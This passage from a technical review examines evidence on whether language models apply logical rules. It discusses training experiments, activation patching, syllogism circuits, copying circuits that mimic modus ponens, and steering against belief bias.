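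On a set of hard problems, removing the step checks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only about 2 points, from 92.6 to 90.3 per cent, but it lowered the share of valid steps by 11 points, from 93.6 to 82.5 per cent.

The researchers then tested the trained model on 51 problems written by people. Some solutions used seven families of rules absent from the training problems. One such rule is that "some A exist" and "all A are B" together imply "some B exist".

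| Valid steps (%) | Rules used in training | Rules not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| After imitating correct proofs | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| After PROOF-R1 | 81.6 | 86.2 |

PROOF-R1 improved Qwen3-8B's use of the unpractised rules at least as much as its use of the practised ones. However, the unpractised rules were new only to this last stage of training. The model's original training text surely contained "some" and "all", and the model already used the rules correctly in nearly two-thirds of steps. The result suggests that training made the model apply rules it already had more reliably, which fits the unreliable-rules hypothesis better than the idea that it learned new rules. The test was also small, and the number of correct final answers rose by only three out of 153.

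Other experiments, most of them using arithmetic, test whether models can combine skills they have learned separately, which Zhao's networks could not do. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved at two skills after reinforcement learning on each, but usually failed problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had seen two-part problems before reinforcement learning improved at problems with three to five parts, while one that had practised only the separate skills did not improve at all. The paper notes that earlier work had found the opposite.

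Training on combined problems also helped larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69.4 per cent after this training, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems. The largest scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

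Some structures remain difficult even after this kind of training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models solved problems with more numbers than before and used arrangements of operations absent from training. But they learned arrangements that divide the work evenly before lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

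*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) comes closest to reversing the result with BERT. It trained a network to follow chains, rewarding only the final answer. After training on problems of at most four steps, the network could also solve problems of up to 11. The theory behind the experiment requires the training data to include enough simple cases. Following a single chain is easier than choosing among 120 rules, so the result doesn't show that the same training would have worked on Zhang and colleagues' problems about Alice.

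## Evidence from inside the model

Controlled training shows what a network learns from known data, but most questions about reasoning concern finished models. Researchers can study these by examining the calculations that turn a question into an answer. Poddar and colleagues, whose best models judged syllogisms almost perfectly, suggested that this approach could show whether those models had learned explicit rules, statistical approximations or a mixture. It requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Those in the experiments below have at most about 32 billion parameters.

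### How researchers look for a circuit

A language model represents each word of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. The model's layers add to these numbers in turn. Small components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour.

The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching, which compares two prompts that differ in one detail. For a syllogism, it works like this:

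1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and record its internal values. The expected next word is C.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are". The link between the premises is gone, so C no longer follows.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one internal value, such as the output of a single head, with the value from the clean run.
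4. Check whether the model's answer moves back towards C.

A common measure of the effect is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for C over B in that run. If the preference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, recovery is 3/4, so the head carries much of the information that matters.

Researchers then test the whole circuit by knocking out heads, for example by replacing their outputs with an average. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when every other head is knocked out.

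Steering changes a model's internal state by adding a direction to it. To find a direction for validity, researchers average the internal states over arguments the model classifies as valid and subtract the average over arguments it classifies as invalid. They then add the result to the state during a new problem to push the model towards answering "valid". If this works, the direction can control the answer, but the model may not normally use it to reach one.

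### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, applied patching to GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 345 million parameters. They used the prompts above and found a mechanism with three stages:

1. Early heads notice that "A are" was followed by B in the first premise, and push the model to repeat B.
2. Other heads register that B has appeared twice, and one head in particular then lowers the probability of B.
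3. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a kind of error correction, unlike the way a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

The circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms about letters, and remained so when the researchers used numbers instead or changed "all A are B" to wording such as "each A is B". The same was true for words when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans". When the premises were false, as in "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Other heads evidently contributed when an argument conflicted with what the model had learned about the world.

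Another test supports this. Replacing A should have no effect, because whether the conclusion should end in B or C doesn't depend on what A is. The replacement changed the model's average preference for C over B by 0.35 per cent when the terms were letters and by about 300 per cent when they were words, though the effect with words varied greatly between examples. The circuit works without any particular topic, but world knowledge can interfere with it.

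Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit on all 15 syllogisms that are valid without assuming that any class has members. The table shows six of them.

| Argument | Model prefers C to B (%) | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A; all B are C; so some A are C | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B; no B are C; so no A are C | 59 | Yes | No |
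| Some A are B; all B are C; so some A are C | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B; no C are B; so no A are C | 8 | No | No |
| No A are B; all C are B; so no A are C | 4 | No | No |

The circuit was necessary and sufficient in all four forms on which the model scored at least 60 per cent, none of which contains "no" or "not". The model's errors also followed word position. In the four forms where both premises end in B, the model preferred B at least 76 per cent of the time. The position of a term would not affect a reasoner who judged by logical form.

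The test is also an imperfect measure of logic. In the second row, "all A are B" is a valid conclusion because it repeats a premise, so the test credits the model for stating a new conclusion rather than for avoiding a fallacy. And because every form in the set is valid, the experiment can't show whether the circuit would still produce C when C does not follow. For example, "All B are A; all B are C; so all A are C" arranges its terms exactly as the first row does, but it is invalid.

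The researchers found similar suppression of the repeated term in larger GPT-2 models, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B, and a variant of it in Qwen 2.5. Despite this similarity, Llama 3.2 1B completed every letter syllogism correctly, while Pythia 1B got 30 per cent right.

### Copying that looks like logic

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to drawing any conclusions about reasoning from base models. They begin with two well-studied circuits that copy text. The first completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by finding the names in the text, suppressing the one that has already appeared twice and outputting the other. The second repeats sequences, so if "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the model will probably follow the next "Harry" with "Potter".

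A model with only these two circuits would correctly complete the modus ponens "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The name circuit would output "Sam" because Ann's name has already appeared twice. The sequence circuit would then add "made dinner", the words that followed "Sam" earlier in the prompt.

If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner", the prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". Sam's name has now appeared twice, so the same two circuits output "Ann" and then "had lunch", which affirms the consequent. Neither circuit contains anything about "if". They would produce the same words if the first sentence were "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner", from which both conclusions follow.

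Chan and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 modus ponens prompts, and turned each into a matching prompt for affirming the consequent. They gave both sets to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and counted how often each model began its reply with exactly the words that copying would produce. Most of the models did so for the great majority of prompts of both kinds.

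A few models, notably the smallest Gemma 3, matched the predicted words less often on the invalid prompts. The mismatches tended to be near misses, such as "Sam makes dinner", or "Ann had dinner" when Ann had eaten lunch, and did not come from detecting the fallacy.

The broader argument is that base models learn to continue text plausibly, and plausible text includes mistakes. A good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that gives a wrong answer may be continuing such a passage. Chan and colleagues compare testing a base model's logic to testing whether a tumour classifier can identify a patient's sex. If the classifier did this less accurately for older patients, we would learn little about a system trained to identify sex. They conclude that we cannot assume instruction-tuned models make the same errors as base models, or that they contain the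 circuits behind those errors.

They consider several replies:

- **Base models learn from high-quality text, which rewards correct reasoning.** They answer that high-quality text contains deliberate errors too, and they found examples in the training data of the OLMo 2 models, including a common mistake about supply and demand.
- **The boundary is blurred, because developers often mix instructions and correct answers into the first stage of training.** They accept this, but point out that nobody removes the faulty reasoning from that stage, whereas later training selects for correct responses.
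- **Steering can make a base model follow instructions or reason at length.** They regard this as a way of meeting their objection, provided the experimenter checks that it has worked.
- **A base model's scores help to predict how well it will do after further training.** They agree, but reply that the later improvement may come from following instructions better and not from reasoning better.

The Ann and Sam test is strong evidence that these base models were not applying modus ponens, because they affirmed the consequent as often as they made the valid inference. It is weaker evidence about how they produced their answers. Chan and colleagues show that copying would be enough to produce them, but they did not look inside the 13 models to check whether the two circuits were responsible. The prompt also ends in "Therefore," which makes a conclusion a likely continuation even when none follows.

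The argument about instruction-tuned models establishes only that later training might change a circuit. Kim and colleagues found almost the same internal patterns in a version of GPT-2 Medium further trained on argumentative texts. But that training did not teach the model to follow instructions, so settling the question requires examining models that have learned to do so.

### Validity and plausibility point the same way

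In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten such models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. The researchers measured the content effect by comparing the models' answers for believable and unbelievable conclusions among arguments of the same validity, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" could not inflate it.

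For each model they calculated a validity direction and a plausibility direction from examples sorted by the model's own answers. In the later layers, either direction could reverse nearly all of the model's answers on the corresponding task. The two directions also had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for harmlessness and for being a broader category never exceeded 0.13.

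Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect (p = 0.017). Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged validity could also reverse its answer, and adding the validity direction could change its answer about whether a statement was true.

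The correlation may be partly a product of the method. The published percentages imply that about 67 per cent of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those it called invalid. Because of this bias, the difference between the average internal states for the two groups would partly reflect plausibility. The similarity could therefore be a result of the content effect as well as a cause. The answer words may also contribute to the similarity, because "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless", and the researchers measured the internal state just before the model chose its answer word.

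They also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They averaged the model's internal states over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to the internal states while the model judged syllogisms. The table compares this method with asking the model for written reasoning.

| Content effect (points) | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, concepts separated | Written reasoning |
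|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The figures for separation come from the layer where it worked best, but they show that a single change to the internal state can remove most of the bias. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed, however, rising from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on belief. If interference from belief were the only thing stopping the model from applying a rule it had, accuracy should have risen more. The paper reports a large rise for Qwen3-14B, to 96.70 per cent, but it gives the same figure for written reasoning, so this may be a copying error.

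Written reasoning reduced the content effect in all ten models without making the two directions significantly less similar. Overlap between the concepts therefore doesn't produce much bias when a model reasons in writing. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises, but they did not test this.

### Steering against content effects

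Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used steering to improve the judgements of eight instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They had a program generate about 16,000 syllogisms, and used 2,400 to find a direction from wrong answers towards right ones. They then added that direction to the internal state:

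new state = old state + α × direction

where α sets the strength, and can be negative. The table shows results on another 2,400 syllogisms. For the first four models, α is the best fixed value the researchers found. The last row uses a method that changes its sign from one argument to the next.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
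| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (variable sign) | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |

Unlike the content effects of Bertolazzi and colleagues, these include the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, as the SemEval measure did, so the two are not comparable. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α improved it on invalid ones. Changing α thus largely shifts the model's answers between "valid" and "invalid", which can lower the measured content effect without reducing belief bias.

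No fixed setting helped Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers varied the sign. Their method compares the model's internal state with stored states from the training arguments. It then takes a vote among the most similar ones on whether the new argument is valid and pushes the model towards the winning answer, so much of the verdict comes from the vote rather than the model.

The jump from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent still means that the model's internal state contained information about validity that its answers did not fully use, as the unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts. However, the test arguments came from the same family of forms as the labelled ones. The internal state might therefore record only an argument's layout, while the stored labels indicate which layouts are valid.

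The steered models showed little sign of a general improvement in logic on other tasks. Valentino and colleagues tried the fixed directions on two other reasoning tests with three models. Two of the six scores rose, by 4.0 and 2.8 points, one stayed the same and three fell. The largest change was a loss of 10 points for Gemma 2 9B. Steering did little damage to the models' ability to predict ordinary English, Chinese and German text, though the damage was again greatest for Gemma.

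*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small networks to convert the model's internal state for a syllogism about dogs, for example, into the state it would have for an argument about A, B and C. The training pulls each state towards those of abstract arguments with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity. As with the stored labels above, an improvement could therefore come from what the networks learned about validity, and not only from removing the topic.

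### What a rule-applying circuit would have to do

A model applies modus ponens only if the same components produce the conclusion when the premises support it and suppress it when they don't, regardless of topic, premise order or added material. The copying circuits fail this test because they also affirm the consequent. If one internal value records whether p is true, changing that value should change the conclusion to match.

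Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, designed a strict version of this last check. Their prompts stated a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then gave eight examples and a new number. If the new number is 7, the answer is "dog". The researchers then copied in an internal state from a second prompt, which swapped the two animals and used the number 3. Its answer is also "dog", but its condition is false. The first prompt would still produce "dog" if the copied state carried the answer, but it would produce "cat" if the state carried the truth of the condition, because its own rule gives "cat" when the condition is false.

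In the middle layers, the answer became "cat" almost every time, but copying a state in which only the animals had been swapped changed almost nothing. These models therefore computed whether the condition was true before they selected the word, and represented the two separately. The result met the criteria the researchers had set in advance in 17 of 18 combinations of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B) and six languages.

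For the step from "true" to "dog", by contrast, the researchers found a direction that switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had practically no effect on any new pair of words. If they had tested only the original pair, they would have wrongly reported a general mechanism for choosing the answer. Other researchers who find a direction and test it on similar material could make the same mistake.

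The models may still have had a rule despite this failure, because a model can apply a rule without storing it as separate, reusable parts, and the search covered only certain kinds of direction. In one respect, the task is easier than judging an argument. Every rule includes an "otherwise", so the model always has something to output and never has to recognise that nothing follows.

### Circuits in models that write out their steps

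In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer deductions in five models (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi-4 and three Qwen3 models). Each problem gave some facts and rules, and the models wrote out a chain of inferences in the style of the prompt's examples. The models' predictions were least certain at three points in each step: choosing a known fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule that fits.

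The researchers looked for the heads behind each choice by altering a fact or rule so that a different choice became correct, then patching heads between the two versions. Patching about 3 per cent of the heads restored nearly all of the original preference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and roughly 60 to 85 per cent of it when the model was deciding whether to stop. The results were similar across three styles of written reasoning.

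The researchers also disabled the most important heads for all three choices, again about 3 per cent of the total. The models still produced text in the right format, but almost none of their inferences were correct. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. On two established logic tests, Phi-4's scores fell to 35 and 41 per cent, close to chance.

These heads respond to changes in the facts and rules, which the copying circuits in the Ann and Sam example did not need to process. But their role may be closer to looking up information than to logic. In one of the printed failures, the model could no longer read the information in the problem, and knocking out the heads also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. A more direct test would change a rule from "if A then B" to "if B then A" and check whether the heads stopped selecting it when A was the only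 known fact.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied immediate answers instead. For example, they told a model that A is true and B is false, defined C as "not A or not B", and asked for the truth value of C. They tested 11 kinds of logical rule on two Qwen3 models and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

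The models used the facts mainly in their early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, which suggests that it reflects the task and not just the word order. On harder problems, the late layers also depended more on the original facts, which may mean that the models had not fully combined them earlier.

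A circuit that applies rules should be this stable, but Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems that a model had answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. Llama and Mistral did so for 35 to 40 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so some of their successes were probably luck. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not explain how models fail.

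The faulty steps in ProofGrid would be good cases for studying a model's internal states, because the model writes such a step in a long proof but rejects it when it stands alone. Comparing the states in the two settings could show whether the information needed to reject the step is missing during the proof or present but unused.
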